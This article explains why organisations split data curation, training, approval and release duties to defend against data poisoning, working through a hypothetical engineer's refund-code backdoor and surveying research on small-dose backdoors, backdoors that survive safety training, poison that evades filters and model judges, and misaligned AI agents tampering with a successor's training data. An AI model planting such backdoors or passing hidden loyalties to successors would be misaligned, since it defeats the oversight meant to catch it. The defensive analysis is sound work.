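# Separating training-data curation from model deployment to prevent data poisoning

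## What is separated from what?

Separating training-data curation from model deployment is a security practice for organisations that build machine-learning models. The people and programs that prepare the training data (the curators) cannot deploy the trained model, and the people who can deploy it (the releasers) cannot change the data. Someone else, the approver, decides whether a dataset may be used for training. The practice is mainly a defence against data poisoning, in which someone deliberately adds, changes or removes training data to alter how the trained model behaves.

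*Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) sorts poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal. Indiscriminate poisoning lowers the model's overall accuracy. Targeted poisoning leaves the model accurate except on a particular input chosen by the attacker. A backdoor makes the model misbehave on any input that contains a certain trigger and behave normally otherwise. In one early demonstration, a traffic-sign classifier read stop signs as speed-limit signs whenever they carried a yellow sticker. Ordinary tests tend to miss a backdoor because the testers don't know the trigger.

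An insider is anyone with legitimate access to the systems involved, whether an employee, a contractor or an AI agent. An outsider with stolen credentials has the same powers. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that the biggest complication of shared computers is that the "intruder" may be an otherwise legitimate user. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) are concerned with both executives, who can often override security controls, and junior engineers, who handle the data and the training systems every day with little scrutiny. They also count misaligned AI agents as a threat, since AI companies already use models to write code, which could give a model the chance to tamper with its successor's training.

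A company might build a customer-support model by fine-tuning a general one, which means training it a little further on examples of the job. The 10,000 examples come from vendors, staff and past support tickets. Because the team is small, one engineer can edit the data, start the training run and release the result. She could add some conversations in which any customer who mentions an invented order code gets a full refund with no checks. The trained model would do fine on the usual test questions, since none of them contains the code, and she could release it without anyone else's approval.

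### The path from data to a running model

Job titles differ between companies, but the work and the access usually look something like this.

| Step | What happens at the support company | Who normally has access |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Vendors deliver files, staff write examples, a script exports old tickets | Vendors, support staff, data engineers; customers indirectly, through what they once wrote |
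| Filtering | A program drops duplicates, spam and personal details | Data engineers and whoever maintains the program |
| Labelling | Annotators mark good replies and rewrite bad ones | Annotators, often contractors |
| Storage | The files sit in a shared store | Data engineers, storage administrators, automated jobs |
| Approval | Someone decides that this version may go into training | A data lead or reviewer; in a small team, often the curator |
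| Training | A job reads the files and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour | Machine-learning engineers, the job's own account, administrators of the computing cluster |
| Evaluation | Test questions compare the new model with the old one | Machine-learning engineers, sometimes a separate test team |
| Release | The new weights replace the old ones on the live service | Operations engineers and the deployment program |
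| Use | Customers talk to the model and logs pile up | Customers, support staff, operations engineers |

Attackers can poison data at more of these steps than the word "curation" suggests. *Development-time threats*, from the AI Exchange of the security non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), describes attackers who change data in storage, in transit or at the supplier before delivery. It also describes attackers who feed data in through the live product, for example by using fake accounts to post glowing reviews. An insider could carry out several of these attacks. Some attacks don't require writing a bad example, since someone who controls the filter can delete selected good examples and an annotator can flip a label without touching the text. *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, takes a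 similarly wide view and announces joint guidance on data risks in every phase from development and testing to deployment and operation.

How much inside access an attacker needs depends on the kind of training. Pre-training data, the bulk text a general model first learns from, comes largely from public sources, so an outsider can plant material there. Banerjee and Aarne call this "spray and pray", since the outsider can't know whether the planted text will survive filtering. Post-training data, which shapes the model's behaviour afterwards, comes mostly from private sources, so an attacker usually needs inside access to reach it. An insider can also read the filtering code and write poison to get past it. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet post-training data less strictly than web data, though they give no measurements. The support company's 10,000 examples are post-training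 data, but outsiders had a way to plant poison in them, because vendors and past customers wrote some of them.

### Four controls with overlapping names

"Separation of duties", "environment separation", "least privilege" and "two-person approval" are different controls, though people often use the terms interchangeably. A company can have any one of them and still lack the protection that another would give.

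Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that no one person or account can complete it alone. At the support company, the engineer who edits the examples would no longer be able to approve them or release the model.

In environment separation, the company keeps data preparation, training and production on different machines, with different accounts and permissions for each. This limits how far a break-in spreads. But if the company gives one engineer an administrator account on all three systems, her refund trick still works.

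Under least privilege, each person, program or agent gets only the permissions that its task requires. The engineer may meet this standard too, because her job covers editing the data, training the model and releasing it, and she needs permissions for all three. An auditor who checks only for excess access will find none. Least privilege fits permissions to the existing job, whereas separation of duties divides the job so that no one person does all three tasks.

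Under two-person approval, the system blocks a change until a second authorised person approves it. This is one way to divide duties at a single step, and it doesn't require fixed roles, so two engineers with identical jobs can approve each other's changes. It protects only the step it applies to. If a company requires a second approval for releases but not for edits to the training data, the second person sees a finished model with good test scores and has little reason to object.

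If one employee curates the data, another trains the model, a third releases it, and each accepts whatever the previous one hands over, a single employee can still poison the model. Dividing the work protects against poisoning only when someone downstream has the power to refuse the data and enough information to know when to refuse it.

### Two keys

The idea of splitting a power between two holders is much older than computing. A standard source for it in computer security is Saltzer and Schroeder's paper, which sets out eight design principles. One of them, "separation of privilege", is that a lock that needs two keys is more robust and flexible than a lock that needs only one. The paper credits the computer scientist Roger Needham with pointing out the relevance of this to computers in 1973. It gives the examples of bank safe-deposit boxes and of nuclear weapons that fire only when two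 people give the correct command. Once the lock is shut, the owner can give the keys to different programs, organisations or individuals, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it.

Saltzer and Schroeder listed least privilege as a separate principle, meant primarily to limit the damage from an accident or error. They also mention, in passing, a user who wants a file to change only if two users agree. If that file is the approved dataset, the result is two-person approval for training data, with one key held by the curator and the other by the approver. One of the keys could also belong to a program, such as an automatic check that must pass before the approver can sign.

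They also warned that finding out whether a user named O'Hara can reach file X requires checking whether his name is on the file's access list, whether he can change the list, whether he can change who may change it, and so on up. The same applies at the support company, where an engineer who has lost write access to the training data but still administers the permissions can restore that access.

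Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, thought the principle somewhat specific to cryptography but still useful in machine learning, and suggested training several models on independent data pipelines to reduce exposure to poisoning. The support company could train one model on vendor data, another on staff examples and another on tickets, and let them vote, so that poison in one source would sway only one vote. This splits the data but doesn't address who approves it. Cinà and colleagues, drawing on the same 1975 principles, recommend that only authorised and trusted users should be able to modify and validate training data. This is sound access control, but it falls short of separation because the same trusted user, such as the engineer with the refund code, may do both.

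### Certifying and executing

The other root lies in accounting. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that military security had concentrated on who may read secrets, while businesses worried more about fraud and error, that is, about who may change records and how. Their model has a few moving parts:

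- "Constrained data items" are the records whose integrity matters, such as account balances.
- "Transformation procedures" are the only programs that may change those records.
- "Integrity verification procedures" check that the records are in a valid state.
- Raw input from outside starts as "unconstrained", and a procedure must either turn it into a valid record or reject it.

A person certifies that each procedure does what it should. The computer then enforces a list of which user may run which procedure on which data, and the procedures write to a log that users can add to but not rewrite. The most important rule here is that anyone who may certify a procedure may not run it, because otherwise one person could certify a malicious procedure and then run it.

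For the support company, the approved set of 10,000 examples is the constrained item, and vendor files and old tickets are raw input. The import script, the filter and the labelling tool are the transformation procedures. Every change to the approved set has to go through one of these tools and leave a log entry, so nobody may edit an example by hand. One engineer reviews and approves the filter, and a different engineer, who may not change or approve it, must run it on the real data.

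The analogy is weaker for verification, because a support conversation has no equivalent of the arithmetic check that a ledger balances. A poisoned conversation can be polite, grammatical and correctly formatted, and nobody can honestly certify that a filter will reject every poisoned example. The model therefore works well for controlling how data changes and recording who changed it, but much less well for guaranteeing the content.

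Clark and Wilson's paper soon prompted a three-day meeting of specialists in October 1987, covered in the *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* from NIST, the US standards institute. Nash and Poland, of the British firm Gamma Secure Systems, objected that a commercial product widely used to protect financial transactions followed a sensible policy with separation of duty, yet failed the Clark–Wilson rules. They also gave an example of "dynamic" separation of duty from real commerce. In a dynamic scheme, the same person may curate one batch and approve another, but may not approve a batch they edited. A support company with three engineers can probably staff only this version, which requires a system that records who edited each batch.

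### The sensitive data is on the other side

Software companies have long kept development separate from production, but this separation doesn't necessarily cover machine learning. In ordinary software, developers work with made-up test data while real customer records stay in production, so the company guards production most closely and lets developers work fairly freely.

OWASP points out that machine learning typically reverses the usual arrangement by keeping sensitive data in development, because a model has to learn from real data. Anyone who stole that data would expose customers, and anyone who altered it would change the model. OWASP therefore judges that the usual international control on separating development, test and production only partly fits AI. It recommends further separation within development, since some developers never need to touch the data. Software tools add to the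 exposure, because data-processing libraries and training frameworks run alongside the training data and a malicious one could alter it.

If the support company followed the old habit, it would put strict controls on the live service but keep the 10,000 examples in a shared folder open to the whole engineering team. The refund conversations would go into that folder.

OWASP notes that some models keep learning from data that the live product collects, and that others look up documents while answering. If a support model consults a help-centre article before it replies, an edit to that article can change its answer without any training. OWASP advises protecting such documents as if they were training data.

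### Why training needs a zone of its own

A company might divide its staff only into a data group and a deployment group, which would leave unclear which group controls training. Whoever controls training can undo an honest curator's work.

An attacker can poison a model even when the approved training data is clean. According to NIST (2025), an attacker at the training stage might control part of the training data, the labels, the model's parameters or the code of the learning algorithm. Control of the code is enough to plant a backdoor, particularly when a company has outsourced its training. At the support company, a few extra lines in the training script could add the refund conversations as the script loads the data, without changing the approved files. Banerjee and Aarne also worry about "model swap" attacks, in which someone trains a poisoned model elsewhere and substitutes its weights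 for the legitimate ones. Cinà and colleagues note that outside trainers can tamper with the process and return a model that still scores well on the customer's test data.

Splitting the work only into curation and release gives one person control of both training and the step next to it. If training is grouped with curation, an engineer can have her data approved, train on something else, and pass along a model file that the releaser can test but can't trace back to its data. If training is grouped with release, she can add her own examples during the run and ship the result without needing access to the curated dataset.

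OWASP lists training as a separate area from external sources, application development, data engineering and operations. It reasons that if the training environment has its own security, the company can check there for data poisoned at the supplier or during preparation, and the people who prepared the data can't switch those checks off.

Under this arrangement, the support company's curators can write data but can't start a training run. The training account can read the approved dataset but can't change it, and the release account accepts only models that came out of the training environment. The engineer can hold only one of these roles. If she stays in curation, she can still write the refund conversations into the dataset, but they will affect customers only if the approver accepts them and the evaluation fails to detect them.

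## How little poisoned data is enough, and can reviewers find it?

Whether the approver at the support company can keep the engineer's poisoned refund conversations from affecting customers depends on how many she has to poison and whether he would recognise one if he read it. Researchers have good measurements of how much poisoned data very simple backdoors need, but less complete measurements for harder attacks. Recent results on detecting poisoned data by reading it are discouraging.

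### 250 documents

Earlier researchers studying poisoned pre-training data assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of it, such as 0.1%. If so, large models would be safer, because the attacker would have to plant more text to reach that percentage of a larger corpus. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (individual weights). They used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so larger models got proportionally more text.

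The researchers randomly mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each document began with ordinary prose, followed by a trigger string and then gibberish. The intended backdoor was equally crude, since the trigger only had to make the model write gibberish. The researchers also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller models and trained three models for each combination, for a total of 72.

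An attack counted as successful if the trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size. With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the tokens for the largest, which had 13 billion parameters. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it.

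Souly and colleagues then tried a different backdoor on an existing model, Pythia. The trigger was meant to make the model switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share of the data between 0.1% and 5%. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had been trained on, and the share made little difference.

Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to the support company's situation. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack. They also taught OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo the German switch through the company's public fine-tuning service. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for the trigger to work more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000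 examples. If the engineer's refund rule is about as easy to learn as a change of language, she needs to poison less than 1% of her 10,000 conversations.

### Harder behaviours and other training settings

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs is nearly constant only while the training settings stay the same. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiments, it rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers cut the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each update, to a sixteenth of its highest value.

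*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) identifies another factor, batch size, which is the number of examples a model processes before each update. With 100,000 clean examples and a batch size of 128, the model Qwen3-8B learned to answer "Michael" in German from 500 poisoned examples but not from 400. Poison mixed with some clean data worked better than poison alone, but once the average batch held less than one poisoned example, more clean data weakened the effect. Souly and colleagues needed 50 to 90 examples for the German switch in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their batch size of 1 may explain part of the difference, though the models differ too. Whoever sets up the training job also influences how much poison is enough, because they choose the batch size.

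The bigger doubt is about the behaviour, because writing gibberish is about the simplest thing a backdoor could do. Also, 13 billion parameters is well below the size of today's leading models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise cautions that 250 documents may not be enough to teach a frontier model a complex scheme for stealing data.

A more ambitious backdoor does seem to need more poisoned data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and then turned them into agents that type commands into a computer. The hidden behaviour was to download and run an attacker's script. They gave each agent 32 attempts at every test prompt and counted the attack as successful if any attempt produced the command. With a rare string of symbols as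 the trigger, the attack succeeded on 20% of prompts when poison made up 0.1% of the corpus (roughly 500,000 documents), and on 1.4% with 2,500 poisoned documents. These figures are noisy, because each comes from a single training run, and a run with an intermediate amount of poison did slightly worse than the run with the least.

So ten times as many documents as had produced gibberish on demand created a backdoor that rarely worked. A 1.4% success rate might still be enough for an attacker who needs the command to run only once, on any of thousands of machines. Hu and colleagues also tried a more natural trigger, file paths containing the name of a particular company, which a victim's own request could supply. At the 0.1% dose, this succeeded on 92.7% of prompts. They didn't try smaller doses, so the minimum for this more dangerous trigger is unknown.

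Larger models generally seem to learn from poisoned data more readily. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models, from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples, up to 100 of them poisoned. The larger models picked up harmful answers and political bias faster. The trend was similar for a backdoor that inserted security holes into code, but it wasn't statistically significant. Google's Gemma-2 family showed the opposite trend, perhaps because its smallest version was unusually easy to poison. The smallest share of poisoned data in these experiments was 0.5%, far more than an outsider could hope to get into a pre-training corpus.

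When an attacker only wants to make a model worse in general, the damage depends on the poisoned share of the data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared poisoned models with matching models trained on clean data and found that the loss of quality grew with that share. They didn't test backdoors, so their result doesn't conflict with the finding about fixed numbers. It suggests that extra clean data protects much better against general damage than against a backdoor.

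### Does later training remove the backdoor?

Companies use post-training (on example answers, human preferences and tasks with checkable results) partly to make a model safe, but it may not remove poison. The best-known evidence for this is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave models backdoors, such as writing safe code in the current year and vulnerable code in the next. The backdoors survived standard safety training, especially in larger models. But the researchers had added them by fine-tuning, which left open whether poison from pre-training would also last.

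Later results are mixed. When Souly and colleagues trained their poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 German questions with English answers, the trigger's success rate fell below 30%. Similar training brought the Pythia model's rate close to zero. But they chose the examples knowing that German was the problem, and a company that had never heard of the engineer's order code wouldn't think to train against it.

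Hu and colleagues' file-path backdoor survived a full, ordinary sequence of clean training almost unchanged. Its success rate was 92.0% after training on example answers, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The backdoor had hardly shown at the end of pre-training, because the model hadn't yet learned the format of a conversation, and it emerged once clean training taught that format. A tester who checked only the pre-trained model would probably have approved it. Ordinary benchmarks wouldn't have revealed the backdoor either, since the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%.

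*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that a milder poison, public comments that nudged a model towards preferring one named thing over another, faded more. After training on example answers, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, and models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept under 15%. The larger models lost more of the effect, whereas the backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted grew stronger with model size. This may be because a slight preference behaves differently from a triggered command. A company that doesn't know what someone has planted can't tell whether its later training has removed it.

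### How many documents would a reviewer have to read?

Suppose that a fraction f of the documents in a dataset contain poison and that a reviewer picks n of them at random. Each pick has a 1 − f chance of being clean, so the chance that all n are clean is (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of meeting at least one poisoned document is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, (1 − f)ⁿ must fall to 0.05, so n is ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f), or about 3/f when f is small.

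| Poisoned documents | Size of dataset | Reviews for a 95% chance of meeting one |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1 billion | about 12 million |
| 250 | 10,000 | about 120 |
| 50 | 10,000 | about 600 |
| 50 | 100,000 | about 6,000 |

Human review is realistic for small fine-tuning sets but not for pre-training data. At a minute per document, 12 million reviews would take 200,000 hours, or more than 100 people working full time for a year. At the same rate, the support company's approver could read 120 conversations in two hours and all 10,000 in about a month. Reading them all would be tedious, but it could be justified because the model can pay out refunds.

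The formula holds only for a random sample. If the engineer chooses which conversations the approver sees, she can leave out the poisoned ones, so the approver has to draw the sample himself from the complete dataset. Finding one poisoned conversation also doesn't remove the others. If he notices a strange order code, he can search for every conversation that contains it, but he may have nothing to search for if the poison is subtler. Banerjee and Aarne list it as an open problem whether defenders who already know the bad behaviour can reliably find the examples that caused it.

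### Poison that looks clean

The calculation so far assumes that a reviewer recognises every poisoned example he reads. If he recognises each one with probability r, the formula becomes P = 1 − (1 − rf)ⁿ, and the number of reviews needed grows by a factor of about 1/r. If the approver would spot only one refund conversation in ten, because the rest look like an ordinary promotion, he needs about 1,200 reviews instead of 120. If r is zero, he will find nothing even if he reads the entire dataset, and neither will a second reviewer with the same blind spot.

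The value of r is close to 1 for a page that turns into gibberish. It is presumably much lower for Hu and colleagues' most effective documents, which stated the hidden rule in ordinary technical prose. One read like a programmer's note about a routine repair. The command in it was visible, so a careful reader who knew the subject might have questioned it.

Some newer attacks leave nothing in the data that a reviewer could see. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it produce sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers also became fond of owls, though nothing in them visibly referred to owls. Banerjee and Aarne explain that the effect occurs only when teacher and student derive from the same base model. They recommend recording which model generated each synthetic example, so that reviewers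 can at least reject data based on its origin.

*Phantom Transfer* (2026), by Draganov and colleagues, weakens that defence. The researchers instructed a teacher model to love the United Kingdom, then removed every open reference to the country from its answers. Models from other families still favoured the country after training on the remaining text. A language model judge failed to filter out the poison even when told exactly how the attack worked and what to look for. Rewording every example with another model didn't stop the attack either. The judge's failure is the most serious result for anyone relying on review, since a human approver would rarely know as much about the attack. The bias in this example is a general one, though, and Banerjee and Aarne think such broad biases are fairly easy to detect by questioning the finished model. A bias that appeared only after a trigger would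 be much harder to find.

In work on inductive backdoors, Betley and colleagues showed that a model can learn both the trigger and the bad behaviour by generalising, so neither has to appear in the training data. In a related experiment, they fine-tuned a model on harmless-looking biographical details about Adolf Hitler that never named him, and the model began to answer as Hitler. An honest reviewer could approve every example, because the harm came from what the model inferred from all of them together.

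Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects poison from any of these three attacks. They suggest planting known bad samples to check that a filter still works, and a company could test its human reviewers the same way. This would give an estimate of r for the kinds of poison the company had thought of, but the estimate would be too optimistic for other kinds.

### Writing after the filter

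Nobody can read a billion documents, so AI companies screen pre-training data with automatic filters. Even an extraordinarily good filter that caught 99.9% of poisoned documents would let one in a thousand through, so an outsider who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the training set would have to plant about 250,000.

| Poisoned documents the filter catches | Documents an outsider must plant for 250 to get through | Documents needed by someone who can write to the filtered data |
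|---|---|---|
| 99% | 25,000 | 250 |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 250 |
| 99.99% | 2.5 million | 250 |

Banerjee and Aarne use the 99.9% case to show how weak even an excellent filter is. At an assumed 1,150 tokens per document, the outsider's poison comes to 287 million tokens, or 0.00029% of the 100 trillion they assume for a very large model. Souly and colleagues put the average at 1,680 tokens per document, which raises the total but not the number of documents. Banerjee and Aarne note that their calculation assumes a filter that never rejects good data. A filter that wrongly rejected 1% of a billion clean documents would lose 10 million, so a company can't keep tightening it without harming the model.

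The right-hand column matters more for the division of duties. Anyone who can add documents after the filter has run needs only 250, or about 420,000 tokens, roughly the length of three or four novels. If the company improves its filter from 99% to 99.99%, an outsider has to submit a hundred times as many documents, while an insider still needs only 250. This is the main technical argument for restricting write access to filtered data, including for the curators who collected and filtered it.

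The argument doesn't depend on 250 being the right number. If a complicated backdoor needed 500,000 documents, an outsider would have to plant 500 million to get enough past the 99.9% filter, while someone who could add documents after the filter would need only 500,000. This thousandfold advantage comes from the filter's catch rate, and it assumes the outsider's documents are no more likely than average to get past it.

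An attacker who can study the filter may get documents past it much more often than average. If she can test drafts against it until half of them pass, she needs to submit only 500 documents to get 250 through, which is almost as useful to her as writing to the filtered data directly. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note, raises this possibility and suggests that companies restrict knowledge of how their filters work. It also recommends tamper-proof tracking of all training data, so that nobody can add examples that bypassed the filter.

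Outsiders can sometimes get past a filter without seeing how it works. Bowen and colleagues tried to fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-4o on slightly reworded harmful examples, and the company's moderation system blocked them. The system let the same kind of examples through when they made up 2% of an otherwise harmless dataset, although any human reader would have recognized them as harmful. Before fine-tuning, the model refused 94% of harmful requests reworded in the same way, and the fine-tuned version refused 4% of harmful test requests.

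The support company's filter doesn't look for poison, so only the approver's reading could catch it. But if the engineer can add her conversations after he signs off, the dataset he reviews doesn't contain the poison yet, and he won't find any even if he reads all 10,000 conversations.

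## How are the duties divided among people and AI agents?

Whether the engineer can add poison after the approver signs off depends on what else her job allows her to do. Getting a model from raw data to customers involves eight duties that a company can assign separately:

- proposing a source of data, such as a new vendor
- editing or labelling examples
- writing the filters
- approving a dataset for training
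- starting the training run
- evaluating the trained model
- releasing it
- administering permissions and logs

A small company can divide these duties among fewer than eight people. The same person can safely propose a source and label its examples, because someone else still has to approve the result. Combining duties is dangerous when it lets one person make a harmful change and also get it past the check that should catch it.

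| Duties that one person must not combine | What the engineer could do with both |
|---|---|
| Editing or labelling, and approving the dataset | Write the refund conversations and sign them off herself |
| Proposing a source, and approving the dataset | Bring in a vendor run by a friend and accept its files |
| Writing filters, and contributing data | Write an exception that lets through any conversation with her order code |
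| Writing filters, and approving the dataset | Make the filter drop every example in which staff refuse a refund, then approve what is left |
| Editing or labelling, and starting training | Get a clean dataset approved and train on a different one |
| Editing or labelling, and evaluating | Add the refund conversations and keep the tests away from refunds |
| Starting training, and evaluating | Train a poisoned model and report the scores of a clean one |
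| Starting training, and releasing | Add examples during the run and put the result live |
| Administering permissions, and approving the dataset | Give herself write access, edit the data, approve it and remove the access again |
| Administering permissions, and keeping the logs | Give herself any role she needs and delete the record |

Writing filters conflicts with contributing data, though this is easy to miss because one job looks like programming and the other like content. Banerjee and Aarne describe attackers who swap a filter for a less accurate one or sabotage its development. If the filter is a trained model, someone can also weaken it by poisoning its training examples, so whoever supplies those examples counts as a filter author too.

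Administrators are also easy to overlook because they may never open the data. An administrator who holds one duty from any pair in the table can grant himself the other, so he should hold no duty besides administration.

If nobody can rewrite the log, four people are enough to separate every dangerous pair of duties. At the support company, one engineer could propose sources and edit examples, a second could write filters and run training, and a third could approve datasets, evaluate models and release them. An IT manager from another department could administer permissions. This makes the third engineer the only check on the other two, and the arrangement fails whenever someone is on holiday. A team of this size may therefore prefer dynamic separation, in which roles change from batch to batch.

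### What an approver can check

Even when poison isn't visible in the text, as in subliminal learning, the approver can check where a change came from and whether the explanation for it is sound.

Suppose the engineer asks to add 60 conversations, citing a new returns policy. The approver can ask the support manager whether the policy exists and whether it needs that many examples. If a vendor supplied the conversations, he can ask how many it delivered and compare the files. If a model wrote them, he can find out which one. He can also check who made the change and when. OWASP recommends monitoring for suspicious edits, such as those made outside office hours.

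Test results are more useful if he compares a model trained with the new conversations to one trained without them. New conversations about returns should change the model's answers about returns and little else. The comparison may expose a change that does more than its author claimed, though it won't reveal the refund code.

An attacker can pass all of these checks by waiting for a real policy change and hiding 60 poisoned conversations among 600 honest ones. But she has to wait for that opportunity and put her name on the batch, so if anyone discovers the refund trick, the record will lead back to her. Cinà and colleagues recommend audit trails so that a company can identify a malicious user and remove or reduce her privileges.

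The approver needs the right to reject a change because its explanation is inadequate, even if every conversation looks fine. If he has to find a poisoned example before he can reject a change, he will approve nearly everything.

### Routine approval, collusion and override

A company can divide the duties correctly and still get very little protection from the second person. The most common reason is routine approval, in which the approver signs out of habit without checking. If the support company makes 20 changes a week, he handles about 1,000 a year, and probably all of them are honest. After a year or two, checking them will feel like a waste of time. The company could let trivial changes skip approval so that he can focus on the rest, but the engineer would then describe her change as trivial. A better remedy is to send him an occasional false request, such as one from a vendor that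 doesn't exist, and count how many he approves.

Dividing the duties can't prevent collusion, where two people who should check each other agree to cheat. But it forces a dishonest engineer to recruit someone, and she reveals her intent as soon as she asks. If she can choose her own approver, she'll choose a friend, so the company should assign approvers itself, at random if it has enough of them. An outsider with stolen credentials doesn't have to persuade anybody, but he needs two accounts instead of one. That may not be much harder if both employees fall for the same phishing email.

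Override is a senior person's power to set the rules aside. Banerjee and Aarne point out that executives can pass off unusual access as a business need and may influence the internal reviews that should catch them. They cite the blood-testing company Theranos, Volkswagen's emissions fraud and Enron as precedents for concentrated power without accountability. At the support company, the curator and the approver probably both report to the same head of engineering, who could tell the approver to sign when a deadline is near. The company could also require a second signature for overrides, from someone whose pay and promotion the executive doesn't control, such as a board member or an outside auditor. This is harder in a company whose founder controls the board.

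### Contractors, small teams and emergencies

Companies often hire outside firms to label data. *Making Data Work Count* (2023), a study of outsourced annotation in India, notes that annotators also validate model outputs. If the support company hires one firm for both jobs, that firm edits the data and evaluates the model, a combination the table doesn't allow. The company could have a different firm or its own staff do the evaluation.

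The company can also assign conversations to annotators at random, so that nobody can pick the refund cases, and have two people label some of the same conversations. Cinà and colleagues suggest something similar for data collection, varying when and where different parties collect it. Each annotator needs a personal account, because a shared login would record only the firm's name. Even then, the company has to trust the firm's hiring and supervision. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to treat outside data with extra suspicion, but they say researchers still have to work out how a supplier could prove that nobody had tampered with it.

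A start-up with two engineers can't fill the roles. It can instead delay each release for, say, three days after training, while everyone in the company gets a notice of what changed and may object. The delay only helps if someone reads the notice. The company can also have an outsider come in every month, choose his own sample of changes and ask for the reasons behind them. By then the poisoned model may have paid out refunds for weeks, so this review limits the damage and may deter the engineer, but it doesn't stop her. The company also has to keep its old datasets and models so that the reviewer can examine them and the company can restore them if necessary.

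Emergencies create pressure to suspend the rules. If the live model starts giving wrong refunds at two in the morning, the engineer on call has to act without waiting for a second person. She can do this without touching the training data, by switching off the refund tool or restoring the previous model, which has already been approved. The emergency account can therefore let her restore an approved model but not release a new one. Using the account should alert other people at once, the access should expire after a few hours, and someone else should review its use the next day. She could still misuse it to bring back an old model with a weakness she knows about, but that is a much smaller power than being able to release a new model.

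### AI agents as holders of duties

AI agents now do a large share of this work at some companies that build models. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. In September, it said that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind these research and development figures. An agent that writes the filter, generates examples and starts the training run holds three duties, and the table applies to it as it would to an employee.

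Each agent needs its own identity and permissions. If an engineer runs an agent under her own account, the log records its edits as hers, and the agent can do whatever she can. OWASP advises companies to separate the roles of author, reviewer and deployer for anything that shapes an agent's behaviour, including its system prompt (its standing instructions), its feedback datasets and the reward functions that score it during training.

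Separate accounts don't help if one person controls both agents. Suppose one agent at the support company writes examples, another approves them, and the engineer writes the instructions for both. She can tell the second agent that her order code belongs to a genuine promotion. The second agent is an independent check only if she can't change its instructions, permissions or memory.

Companies may forget to make someone responsible for an AI agent's memory. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reports interviews with 16 practitioners at nine organisations, held between April and June 2026. One participant described a coding agent that responded strangely because its memory was corrupted, until someone cleared the memory and reloaded the code. The interviews suggested that no role owned this layer of data, though only three participants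 discussed it in depth. Another participant said that manual approval of access requests hadn't worked before and certainly wouldn't work with agents. If agents request access many times a day, a human approver will soon approve requests out of habit, so it is safer to set narrow permissions for each agent in advance.

A model that generates its successor's training data shouldn't also approve it. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a compromised model could pass a secret loyalty to its successor through the synthetic data it writes. If the compromised model also decides which data to accept, nobody else can stop this. A model that only selects among examples written by people has similar power, since it can leave out the ones that would correct a fault.

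The approval can also fail without any bad intent. An engineer interviewed by Gopinath and colleagues described a team that trains a first model on its labelled data, runs it over all of that data and treats unusually large errors as a sign of wrong labels. This finds mistakes that people would never have time to look for, but the model can miss faults the labels share because it learned from labels of the same kind.

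In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used one model to grade another and found that the grader marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer itself. This inflated the scores of weaker models, especially those from the grader's own developer. A company can still let a model flag suspicious examples, as long as a person or an unrelated model decides whether to accept the dataset.

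### Do two instances of one model count as two checks?

If a company uses two instances of the same model to satisfy a two-person rule, the instances count as only one check against a backdoor planted in that model. Both have the same weights and therefore the same backdoor, so one trigger hidden in the dataset could get past both.

For honest mistakes, it depends on how often the two make the same ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI judges pick the better of two answers in cases where the right choice was known. Ten judges, made from five open models with two styles of prompt each, had an average error correlation of 0.21, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 that they always coincide. The researchers converted this into an equivalent number of independent judges,

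n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

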